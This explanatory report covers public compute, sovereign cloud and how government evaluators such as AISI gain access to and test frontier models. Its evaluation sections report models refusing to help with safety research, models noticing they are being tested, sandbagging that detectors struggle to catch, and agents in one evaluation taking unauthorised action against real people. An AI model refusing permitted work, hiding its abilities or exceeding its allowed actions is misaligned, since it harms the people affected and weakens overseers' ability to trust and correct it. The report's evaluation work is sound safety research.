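# Public compute and sovereign cloud as a condition for accountable AI

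## What public compute and sovereign cloud are, and what is claimed for them

Public compute is computing power that a state owns or pays for and shares under publicly set rules. A sovereign cloud is a cloud service designed to prevent foreign governments and companies from reading its data, controlling it or switching it off, though experts dispute how far any given service achieves this. Governments usually justify spending on either as support for scientific research, domestic industry or national security. Some supporters also argue for it because a few companies own most of the machines that run powerful artificial intelligence (AI), and outsiders without machines of their own cannot check what those companies build.

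A developer is accountable, as the term is used here, when someone outside the company can find out what its model does, judge the result against a standard and make the company answer for it. Computing power most directly affects whether outsiders can find out what the model does.

### Models and the machines that run them

"Compute" means the processing power, memory and networking used to train or run AI models. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, divides it into hardware (the chips), software that makes the chips usable (such as Nvidia's CUDA), and infrastructure (the servers, cabling and cooling of a data centre). The chips are accelerators, built for AI calculation. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once and were originally designed for video games.

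Training a model means adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, until it performs well on its training data. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, and Davies and Vipra estimate that training it took thousands of GPU-years and cost millions of dollars. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computing per question, but every question adds to the total. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further for a particular task. Not every chip is suited to all three. The OECD, in *AI compute*, classes Nvidia's H100 as fit for training, fine-tuning and inference, the A10 for fine-tuning and inference, and the T4 for inference alone.

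The kind of facility that houses the chips also matters. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) distinguish scientific supercomputers, which public agencies, universities and national laboratories run for researchers, from the private clusters on which companies develop and serve their own models. They warn against treating these as interchangeable with each other or with a cloud region, which is a local group of data centres from which a provider sells computing services. A supercomputer may rank high in a published list but be poorly suited to model training or closed to outside researchers, and the presence of a cloud region does not show the price or number of accelerators on offer.

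The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and lets outsiders send requests through an API, an interface to a model running on someone else's servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it themselves if they have a powerful enough machine. In *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) call open weights "inert" until somebody supplies the compute, tools and engineering to use them. They also point out that without the training data and the record of how the developer shaped the model, outside researchers can observe its outputs but cannot verify claims about its safety.

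### Owning, renting and controlling

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), they rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. States also pay for accelerators they neither own nor run when they give start-ups vouchers to spend with commercial cloud companies. Davies and Vipra define public compute by its funding alone, so their term covers these vouchers as well as national supercomputers.

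Control over compute is harder to define than ownership. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) uses three measures: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the accelerators. A data centre in Germany that an American company owns and fills with Nvidia chips is German by the first measure and American by the other two.

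Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, catalogued 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, using public reports up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of their value, and 56% of the value among projects reported to involve AI. The estimate is rough because the researchers could identify no operator for about half the projects, but it suggests that a country can host data centres without controlling them. On their account, a government has control when it can compel access to data, restrict the use of the machines or enforce its rules, and the operator's home government may also have a legal claim. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, make the same distinction for data, since a law can require companies to store data inside the country while foreign firms continue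 to manage it.

### Who holds AI compute now

Twenty years ago, most of the world's most powerful computers belonged to government laboratories, but AI has changed that. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, each with at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine of its day. Over that period, companies' share of total performance rose from 40% to 80%, and the public sector's fell below 20%.

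Over those years, the performance of leading public systems grew 1.9-fold a year, while that of leading company systems grew 2.7-fold. In 2019 the top machine was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 accelerators. By March 2025 it was Colossus, built by the AI company xAI, with 200,000 accelerators and hardware worth about $7 billion. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, though Pilz and colleagues believe the overall distribution is broadly representative.

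Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has newer estimates of who bought the world's AI chips. Its *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 63% in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone holds about a quarter and Chinese companies together hold just over 5%. Pilz and colleagues gave China 15%, but they counted machines by location, in a sample drawn from public reports. Epoch AI counted purchases by Chinese companies and excluded smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad.

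These ownership figures don't include an updated public share. Whatever Western states own is part of the remaining quarter or so, along with the holdings of xAI, private firms that buy their own chips, and "neoclouds", the newer cloud companies that specialise in AI. Around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 were for what it calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the US support or facilitate, but Epoch AI finds that companies rather than states appear to own most of these projects.

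Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, with wide margins of error. Japan's public ABCI 3.0 system opened in January 2025 with 6,128 H200 chips, each about as fast as an H100 in raw arithmetic. OpenAI's fleet was therefore about 280 times larger. A public system would have to close that gap to match a frontier AI company (one whose models are at or near the highest capability of their time), but testing a model takes less compute than building it and serving it to the world.

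AI computing hardware is just as unevenly distributed across countries. Hawkins and colleagues surveyed nine large cloud providers with about 70% of the global market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found accelerators in 132 of 225 cloud regions, across 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training. Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. "Public cloud" in this research means a commercial service open to any paying customer, not a state-owned one. An earlier paper, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), divided countries into a Compute North with training hardware, a Compute South equipped mainly to run models, and a Compute Desert with neither.

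Only 26 of the 132 regions were in the United States, but American companies operated 87 AI hubs worldwide, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI development*. That article covers the same research, though its count of countries differs by one. If sovereignty requires both a domestic location and a domestic owner, only the United States, China and a few European countries qualify. The survey leaves out small local providers. Finding a chip model in a region also does not show how many of those chips are there, a limitation the OECD notes in its own similar data.

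### The argument from accountability

Davies and Vipra describe a "compute divide" between a few rich companies and everyone else. University researchers cannot do the work that needs the most compute, so talent moves to industry, which weakens independent research and third-party assessment of AI systems. They add that safety research may not get done where it does not fit commercial priorities.

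Tan and colleagues write that a developer may give an outside auditor access through its API, perhaps with credits worth $1,000 or more, but can still monitor what the auditor does and withdraw the access. They add that the auditor often cannot confirm which version of the model it is testing, or whether customers use that version. Prabhakar and colleagues argue that a state with substantial public compute can support independent testing directly.

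Joined together, these claims make an argument in four steps.

1. Holding a developer to account requires tests by people independent of that developer.
2. Testing a powerful model requires compute, sometimes more than a university or charity can afford.
3. Testers who rely on compute that the tested company controls are not fully independent, because the company can watch, limit or end their work.
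4. The state should therefore have compute of its own and make it available to independent testers.

In its *UK Compute Roadmap*, the UK government guarantees dedicated compute for the AI Security Institute (AISI), the state body that tests frontier models.

The argument is strongest for open-weight models, which testers can run without anyone's permission and for which computing power may be the main thing they lack. It is weaker for closed-weight models because the monitoring and revocable access that concern Tan and colleagues result from running the model on servers its developer owns or rents. A public supercomputer of any size does not change that unless the developer agrees, or is legally required, to let the model run elsewhere.

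An evaluator does not need state-owned compute to be independent of the company it is testing, because it could rent from an unrelated provider. But such providers are hard to find. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are almost certainly the three largest AI clouds, and Epoch AI notes that all three have internal teams working on large models. Neoclouds are an alternative, but the largest of them, CoreWeave, has OpenAI as a customer.

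### The argument from dependence

A separate argument concerns bargaining power, and it would hold even if every evaluator had all the chips it wanted. The NZ Herald reported that some officials are alarmed that the need for compute has left them beholden to foreign companies and governments. Vili Lehdonvirta, who worked on the Oxford surveys of cloud regions, compared the possible influence of compute producers with that of oil-producing states.

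1. A regulator's orders carry weight only if the state can live with the consequences of enforcing them, including the loss of the supplier.
2. A state whose public services and businesses run on one foreign supplier's machines or models could not live with that loss at short notice.
3. The supplier, or its home government, can therefore ignore the rules or bargain them down.
4. The state needs enough capacity of its own to fall back on.

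In the Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* (2026), García-Herrero and Dutta argue that rules with no fallback capacity behind them "can be disregarded precisely when they matter most". They call for just enough control, above all over pooled compute, to make rules credible and dependence reversible. They do not ask states to make everything from chips to models at home, which they think only the two leading powers can afford.

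The strength of this argument depends on how believable a supplier's threat to withdraw is. A supplier that leaves a large market loses that revenue, so a big customer such as the EU has some leverage even without a fallback, though a small country has much less.

The two arguments also call for different machines. An evaluator worried about independence could use foreign hardware, provided the tested company did not control it, while a government worried about dependence could be satisfied by a private domestic cloud that no public body owns and no evaluator uses. Sovereign cloud mainly addresses dependence, and buying it does not in itself equip anyone to test a model. The aims of reducing dependence and holding AI developers accountable may even conflict. Richardson and colleagues see American operators abroad as a way for the US government to govern AI internationally, with data centre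 companies keeping records and checking developers' commitments. Moving work to operators outside American jurisdiction would put it beyond that form of oversight, though other oversight might replace it.

### The case for "public AI"

The fullest statement of the hopes for public compute comes from a loose movement for "public AI". *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, defines public AI as AI with transparent governance, public accountability, fair access to core components such as data and models, and a clear public function. Its concern is as much political as technical, because "public oversight erodes" when a handful of firms decide how AI is built and used. The paper aims to keep at least one fully open-source model, with its data and code published as well as its weights, available at close to the frontier.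 It recommends public compute, support for open-source development and investment in skilled people to achieve this.

These advocates also grade projects on a six-level "gradient of publicness". Commercial software that a company gives away is at level one. Government-funded supercomputers, including the EU's AI factories, reach only level three. OLMo, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is at level five because it relies on commercial compute. Level six is for projects with public data, models and machines, such as Spain's Alia.

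Tan and colleagues, several of whom work for the Public AI Network, reach a similar position starting from open-source software. Free software flourished because contributors could use ordinary computers, which are not enough for large AI models. They conclude that openness will not democratise access without public funding for running and adapting models as well as training them. They want institutions answerable to the public, such as national laboratories and universities, to host the models. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, makes a related point about poorer countries, where an openly licensed system may stay out of reach because the data, machines and expertise are elsewhere. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* also treats public compute as a key enabler of public AI, which it links to transparency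 and accountability.

Davies and Vipra are sympathetic but less enthusiastic. They found that most of the schemes they studied mainly serve academic researchers, and that wider public-interest uses are poorly served.

### Doubts, and what would count as success

Davies and Vipra warn that public money may subsidise the dominant companies, especially when it is given as vouchers. Tan and colleagues concede that Europe spread scarce resources across so many publicly funded language models that no project had enough compute to reach the frontier. Brookings (2026) doubts that full sovereignty is practical, given choke points that range from minerals to talent, and proposes "managed interdependence", in which countries form alliances and use a range of suppliers. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, thinks that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than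 owning it. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* describes AI sovereignty as an ambiguous idea, though governments are investing heavily in it and Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI are selling products to meet the demand. Prabhakar and colleagues think public compute makes some commitments easier to carry out, but deny that it determines the quality of regulation.

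Calling public compute a "condition" for accountable AI can mean that it is necessary, sufficient or helpful. It is necessary if nobody could hold a developer to account without it. One solid case of outsiders doing so on rented or borrowed machines would disprove this. It is sufficient if accountability follows wherever a state has the machines. A country with a large supercomputer but no independent tests of the models its citizens use would disprove that. It is helpful if it makes independent testing more likely, cheaper or more thorough.

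Claims about how much public compute contributes to accountable AI vary in strength. García-Herrero and Dutta say that some fallback compute is necessary for credible rules. Sieker and colleagues also ask for skilled people and open models, so they presumably don't think compute is sufficient. Prabhakar and colleagues claim only that public compute can support testing. The claim that public compute is helpful is the easiest to defend, since almost any extra resource helps somebody. Justifying public spending on that basis requires a comparison with what the same money would buy in expert staff, enforceable rights of access or rented accelerator-hours.

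## What access a government evaluator needs to a model

How much a government evaluator can learn about a model depends first on the access the developer grants. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) sorts access into three levels. Black-box access means sending requests and reading the replies. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings and the ability to train it further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access gives full access to the inner workings. The model can stay on the developer's servers at all three levels, so none of them requires the state to own accelerators. Only an evaluator that holds the weights needs to own or rent machines that can run the model.

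### From queries to weights

With the same API access as any customer, an evaluator can test what the product does in ordinary use and how easily a user can get around its safeguards with prompts. If the model breaks into a test system, it can do at least that much, which *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a lower bound on capability. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have refused to try, or a better prompt might have worked. Limits on the number of requests can also leave the evaluator with too few results for reliable statistics.

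All this work runs on the developer's machines, where the developer can record every request. This matters more to a government than to most testers. When the UK government founded AISI, it argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these draw on very sensitive knowledge. A test question based on that knowledge reveals some of it to whoever operates the server, unless the developer agrees not to look and the government trusts it to keep its word.

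A developer can also give an evaluator API access with some or all of the safeguards removed. Some safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that scan requests and replies for dangerous content, and the developer can switch these off for a chosen account. The model's tendency to refuse comes from its training, so to remove it the developer has to supply a different version, known as "helpful-only", that never had the safety training. The evaluator can then measure what the model could do for someone who got past the protections. The developer may also show the evaluator the model's full chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Charnock and colleagues say this helps to distinguish a refusal, or an apparent underperformance, from a real limit on the model's ability. All of this still counts as black-box access, and the developer runs the model and decides which safeguards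 to remove.

AISI told CyberScoop that its standard practice is to test cyber abilities with developers' classifiers turned off. It had also allowed internet access, and in one routine evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI accepted that its choices had "to some degree" enabled this. An evaluator who asks for a model without its safeguards must therefore also contain it.

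Fine-tuning goes further by training the model on examples the evaluator supplies, which can bring out harmful abilities that the original safety training had suppressed. This gives a better estimate of the most a model can do, and it is especially useful where customers will be able to fine-tune the model themselves. The evaluator does not need its own accelerators, because the developer can accept the examples through an API, do the training and keep the new weights. However, the developer can then see the examples and filter out any it does not like, unless it has agreed to accept them all.

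Evaluators can inspect a model's internal activity by looking at its activations, the numbers its layers produce as it processes text. They can build detectors for patterns in the activations, such as those that accompany lying, or change the activations and watch how the model's behaviour changes. Gradients, which measure how a small change inside the model would alter its output, help evaluators search for weaknesses. According to Charnock and colleagues, such methods can uncover dangerous abilities that questioning misses. These methods also make it easier to find backdoors, hidden triggers that switch a model to different behaviour.

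Developers have reason to be wary of giving evaluators fuller access. Researchers have worked out details of a model's architecture just from the probabilities it assigned to possible next words, and fuller access could help someone reconstruct parts of the weights. Charnock and colleagues suggest offering the tools through an API, so that the weights never leave the developer's servers, or inviting evaluators to work on site. The developer can still limit what evaluators see.

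An evaluator that holds the weights can do everything described so far on machines the developer does not control. The developer sees none of the tests and cannot change or withdraw the model halfway through. It also cannot keep the safeguards on. The US standards agency NIST (2026), which includes CAISI, notes that whoever hosts an open-weight model can circumvent them.

Access to a model's weights does not give an evaluator the training data, the developer's own test results, or the filters and tools that surround the model in the finished product. Charnock and colleagues treat such information and time as separate parts of access, and think that more of one cannot simply make up for less of another.

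### What AISI runs, and where

AISI's *Engineering Playbook*, a guide to building an evaluation capability published in June 2026, divides the necessary infrastructure into five layers. AISI does not say which layers require state-owned hardware, but its descriptions make this fairly clear.

| Layer | What it does | Need for the state's own hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Sets up, runs and scores tests, using AISI's open-source toolkit Inspect | None; the software runs on ordinary computers or any cloud |
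| Isolate | Contains models while they run untrusted code, with stricter containment for riskier work | Usually none, though very secret tests might justify it |
| Connect | Passes requests to companies' models, keeps records and controls spending | None; the companies run the models |
| Run | Gives researchers their machines, data and computing power | None; AISI uses a commercial cloud |
| Scale | Hosts the largest open-weight models for tests and research | Needs many accelerators, owned or rented |

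AISI confirms in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* that its research platform is built on AWS, Amazon's commercial cloud service. AISI engineers had several frontier models attack a test copy of the platform. For less than £150, one model found a chain of five steps that let an ordinary user reach other users' data. AISI has since fixed the flaw, which was in how its environment separated users. A state-owned machine with the same settings could have had the same problem.

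It is less clear where the Scale layer runs. AISI promises "supercomputer-scale inference" but names no supercomputer in its summary of the *Playbook*. In its job advertisement *Software Engineer*, AISI mentions a platform for hosting open-weight models and asks for experience with "AWS or other cloud providers", so some of the hosting may be on a commercial cloud too.

Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer, at the University of Bristol, is the obvious public machine for this work. It has 5,448 Nvidia superchips, each combining a GPU with a conventional processor, according to the university's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. Its user guide, *Distributed vLLM Inference*, explains how to run one large model across several nodes of four superchips each. In summer 2026 the university was still preparing a service that would run models for a wide range of users, according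 to its *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*.

AISI does use Isambard-AI for research. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes a project by AISI and Geodesic Research, a non-profit group, on whether stories about deceptive AI in the training data make a model behave worse. The researchers built language models from scratch so they could control all the training data. None of these accounts describes AISI testing closed models on Isambard-AI, and AISI would have little reason to run those tests there while the models stay on their developers' servers.

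### A closed model before release

In late 2025 Anthropic gave AISI a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. AISI compared it with two earlier Anthropic models and OpenAI's GPT-5.

AISI gave each model the role of a research assistant inside an AI company and asked it to help study or change the behaviour of another model, or sometimes of itself. To make the setting realistic, AISI imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and worked out how it operates by intercepting the requests it sent to Anthropic's servers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran the tests, playing the user and producing the results of any tools the tested model called. AISI therefore relied on Anthropic for the model that ran the tests as well as for three of the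 four models tested.

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models, though the two newest Anthropic models often refused to help with safety research that they described as concerning. The team treats this as only initial evidence. A model might misbehave only when it is confident that nobody will catch it, and the Opus 4.5 preview raised the possibility that it was being tested in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. The team could read the full chain of thought for Anthropic's models but not for GPT-5, so they had less evidence of why GPT-5 answered as it did. For one comparison, they had to use the released version of Opus 4.5 because of "availability issues" with the preview.

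Both of these limits came from what the developers made available, so more state-owned accelerators would not have removed them. Developers also limit how much time evaluators get. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most external evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and the testing company Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

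### The Kimi K3 test

Open-weight models should suit a state with its own supercomputer much better than closed ones. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 through its own services on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and reported the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

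One of the joint assessment's two parts was ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task gives a model a known flaw in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and the model must produce a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for cyberattacks the month before. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

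The other part, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network has no defenders and was built with a route through it, so the institutes conclude only that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it a way in.

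Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes had tested the closed American models with safeguards off. They do not name the host that ran Kimi K3, but they published before the weights were due for release, so they presumably used Moonshot's service or another host with early access. Kimi K3's "hosting setup" limited them to a selection of their cyber tests. The estimate of its overall ability rests on ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than the estimates for the other models.

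At that point, the two governments were in much the same position with an open-weight model as with a closed one. That changed when Moonshot published the weights, as TechInformed reports in *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The article says the model has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page lists them as four-bit numbers, so they take up about 1.4 terabytes. Each node of Isambard-AI, Britain's public supercomputer, has about 864 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need at least two of the machine's 1,362 nodes, and more in practice to leave room for the calculations. Isambard-AI is easily large enough to run the model, although a full set of tests would need much more computing time than the size of a single copy suggests.

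AISI had already planned to repeat its work on Kimi K3 once it could get the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, without using the developers' own services. AISI does not say whether it rented from another company or used its own platform.

### Voluntary agreements and Article 92

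AISI has no legal power to demand a model, and it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. In early 2024 it began testing models before their release. It signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026. In the US, CAISI's predecessor made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The British and American institutes had agreed that April to test models jointly and share access to them, and by the end of the year they had together tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

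A company can leave a voluntary arrangement or offer less than the evaluator wants. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that if a developer refuses AISI access before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public, and calls this the institute's clearest failure. But voluntary access has also given AISI things that might be hard to specify in law. One of its job advertisements, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, offers work with reasoning traces from several companies, which AISI calls a unique advantage.

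Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model. It can do this to check compliance with the Act when the information a company has supplied is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientific experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and can request access through an API or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A company that does not give access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

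The Commission could not enforce these rules before 2 August 2026, so any use of Article 92 is very recent and offers little practice to compare with AISI's. The article does not mention weights. Its phrase about further technical means may be broad enough to cover them, but a company would probably argue that an API with the right tools is sufficient. If that argument succeeded, the Commission would need skilled testers and somewhere to run their software, but no supercomputer. Otherwise, it would need a machine secure enough to hold the weights, which are among the most valuable files in the industry.

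Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice must give external evaluators "appropriate" access, which the code defines only by reference to best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues propose matching these terms to their black-box, grey-box and white-box levels of access. They would keep black-box access for minor updates and models that pose little systemic risk, and use white-box access for models with a large jump in ability or when the decision to release depends on the results. Regulators have not adopted this reading of the code.

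### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave might ease the conflict over weights. It is a protected area of a computer that keeps data encrypted from everyone outside it, including the computer's owner. Each side can first get a cryptographic proof from the chip of which program is running. The developer would then load its weights and the evaluator its tests, and the enclave would run the tests and release only the results that both sides had agreed to share. The evaluator never gets a copy of the weights and the developer never sees the test questions, which would also answer the worry about secret national-security tests.

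The enclave could be in a public supercomputer, the developer's data centre or a commercial cloud. Because it protects both sides from the machine's owner, it matters less who the owner is. A public machine would still have the advantage that a company could not switch it off during a test.

Enclaves are not yet ready for routine use on frontier models. Charnock and colleagues say that the tools must become easier to operate and more efficient on large computations, and that all parties still have to be online at the same time. Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because they rely on its proof. An evaluator who wants to follow up a surprising result may find that the agreed program does not allow it, while a program flexible enough to allow anything could leak the weights. An enclave also does not ensure that the developer loads the real model.

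### From having compute to assessing a model

Britain already had Isambard-AI when AISI tested Opus 4.5 and Kimi K3, but the machine was no use without the models' weights, which the developers kept. AISI has tested closed models using a commercial cloud and the developers' own servers, so it has not needed state-owned accelerators for those tests. Such accelerators might have allowed deeper tests if the companies had agreed to hand over the weights.

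This matters because the models a government most wants to test are usually closed. AISI said that in its first year it concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art. The most capable models in its cyber tests have always been closed-weight, and in mid-2026 the best open-weight models it had measured were four to seven months behind. The models that a state with a supercomputer can test most freely therefore trail the most advanced ones by several months. They are still worth testing, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release and because by mid-2026 the gap had narrowed from the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025.

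Even with both the weights and the machines, an evaluator may not find what it is looking for. AISI ran a game in which one team trained models to hide their abilities, which is called sandbagging, and another team tried to identify them. According to *Introspection Adapters* (2026), the second team tried ten methods, including careful prompting, inspection of internal activity and further training, and none identified the sandbagging models reliably. A newer method did somewhat better on the same models. It adds a small set of extra weights that trains a model to describe what it has learned. The two sandbagging models then reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, against 15.8% for comparable models that were not sandbagging. That difference is a useful warning sign but far from proof, and the models did not describe the particular behaviour they had learned. The method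 also requires access to the weights or the developer's help, so better techniques could make deep access more valuable than it is today.

Public compute most clearly helps researchers develop such techniques, because they can build and alter their own models without asking a company for anything. Geodesic Research says its study *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) was possible only because AISI gave it access to Isambard-AI. The study also used free API credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate training text and grade the results with the companies' models.

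## How much computing power a safety evaluation takes

The compute an evaluation takes depends on how many tasks the evaluator sets, how many times the model tries each one and how long it may work on each try. The latest models work as agents, giving a computer a command, reading the result and choosing the next command, sometimes thousands of times. Every step uses tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Researchers call the computing power used to process these tokens test-time compute.

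### Why a capped test gives a lower bound

Evaluators usually limit the tokens, time or money a model can use, to keep tests affordable. If the limit is 10 million tokens and a model would need 12 million to break into a test server, the test records a failure, just as it would for a model that could never break in.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from AISI, express this as a formula. For a pass-or-fail task, let κ be the number of tokens an attempt has used when it first succeeds. Its score at a budget of t tokens is then:

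S(t) = 1 if κ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

An attempt that never succeeds scores 0 at every budget. The average score over all attempts can only rise or stay level as the budget grows, and a capped test measures that average only at the cap. If the average is still rising there, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

A level curve does not prove that the model has reached its limit either, because a different scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory) might get better results from the same number of tokens. The formula is also lenient, because it counts an attempt as a success if any of its submitted answers is right. This suits hacking better than medical advice, since an attacker can see whether a break-in worked. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of their tests.

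Evaluators can't keep raising the budget forever. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, say the absolute limit of a model's capabilities is increasingly hard to establish. They suggest asking what someone with particular resources could get from the model in a given time. Evaluators could then stop at a few hundred dollars per attempt when testing for misuse by a lone criminal, but would need a far larger budget to test for misuse by a hostile state.

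### What larger budgets revealed

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests that AISI ran alongside Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. Each used part of its own private set of hacking tasks. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns per attempt, and AISI allowed 50 million tokens. No model can process that much text at once, so AISI's software replaced older parts of the record with summaries.

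Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues count 71 tasks in this set, so 8% is about six. Even so, the tasks a model solves last are often the hardest, and those matter most to someone looking for dangerous abilities.

The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That increase in budget is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds between five and six percentage points. The next such gain would require another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the one after that another 100 million.

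Larger budgets also raise estimates of how long a task AI can handle. AISI measures this with an "80% time horizon", the length of the tasks a model completes four times in five, measured in hours of skilled human work. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* put the horizon of the most advanced models on its cyber tasks at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

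The larger budget also made progress look faster. AISI had earlier used the 2.5-million-token cap to estimate that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. For models released in the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so each doubling takes about five-eighths as long. A government that relied on the lower-budget figures would overestimate how much time it had to prepare.

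AISI's explanation is that longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts them off first. It compared 78 of its own tasks with 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, using the successful attempt at each task that took the fewest tokens. Token use rose in proportion to the time a human needs for the task, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed "The Last Ones", the 20-hour network attack that AISI also used to test Kimi K3.

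AISI adds that an agent uses millions of tokens on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long one. These figures can only be loose orders of magnitude, because even if token use rose in proportion to task length (a power of 1.0), a 40-hour week would take only 40 times as many tokens as an hour. AISI also warns that individual tasks vary widely around the trend and that it has tested only cyber and software tasks.

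The token budget can also affect comparisons between open-weight and closed-weight models. AISI compared them on 70 narrow cyber tasks, allowing five attempts at each task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so the gap AISI found might be different at 50 million tokens per attempt.

### Where more tokens help little

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on 398 tasks in five sets outside cybersecurity. Each model attempted each task ten times and received feedback on whether its answers were right in only five of those attempts. That makes nearly 24,000 attempts, each capped at between 5 million and 30 million tokens.

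According to AISI, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. The paper shows much smaller gains on the same two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, because it starts from the largest budgets that other evaluators normally use. Raising the budget from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens added 1.3 percentage points on TerminalBench, and raising it from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro. A 1 million token budget is therefore too low for these tasks, but the largest budgets in normal use already reveal most of the performance this method can find.

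Mathematics and academic questions had more room for improvement. Models gained 11.7 points on a subset of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, when the budget rose from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million. This figure is uncertain because the subset had only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, models gained 11.9 points when the budget rose from 64,000 to 5 million tokens.

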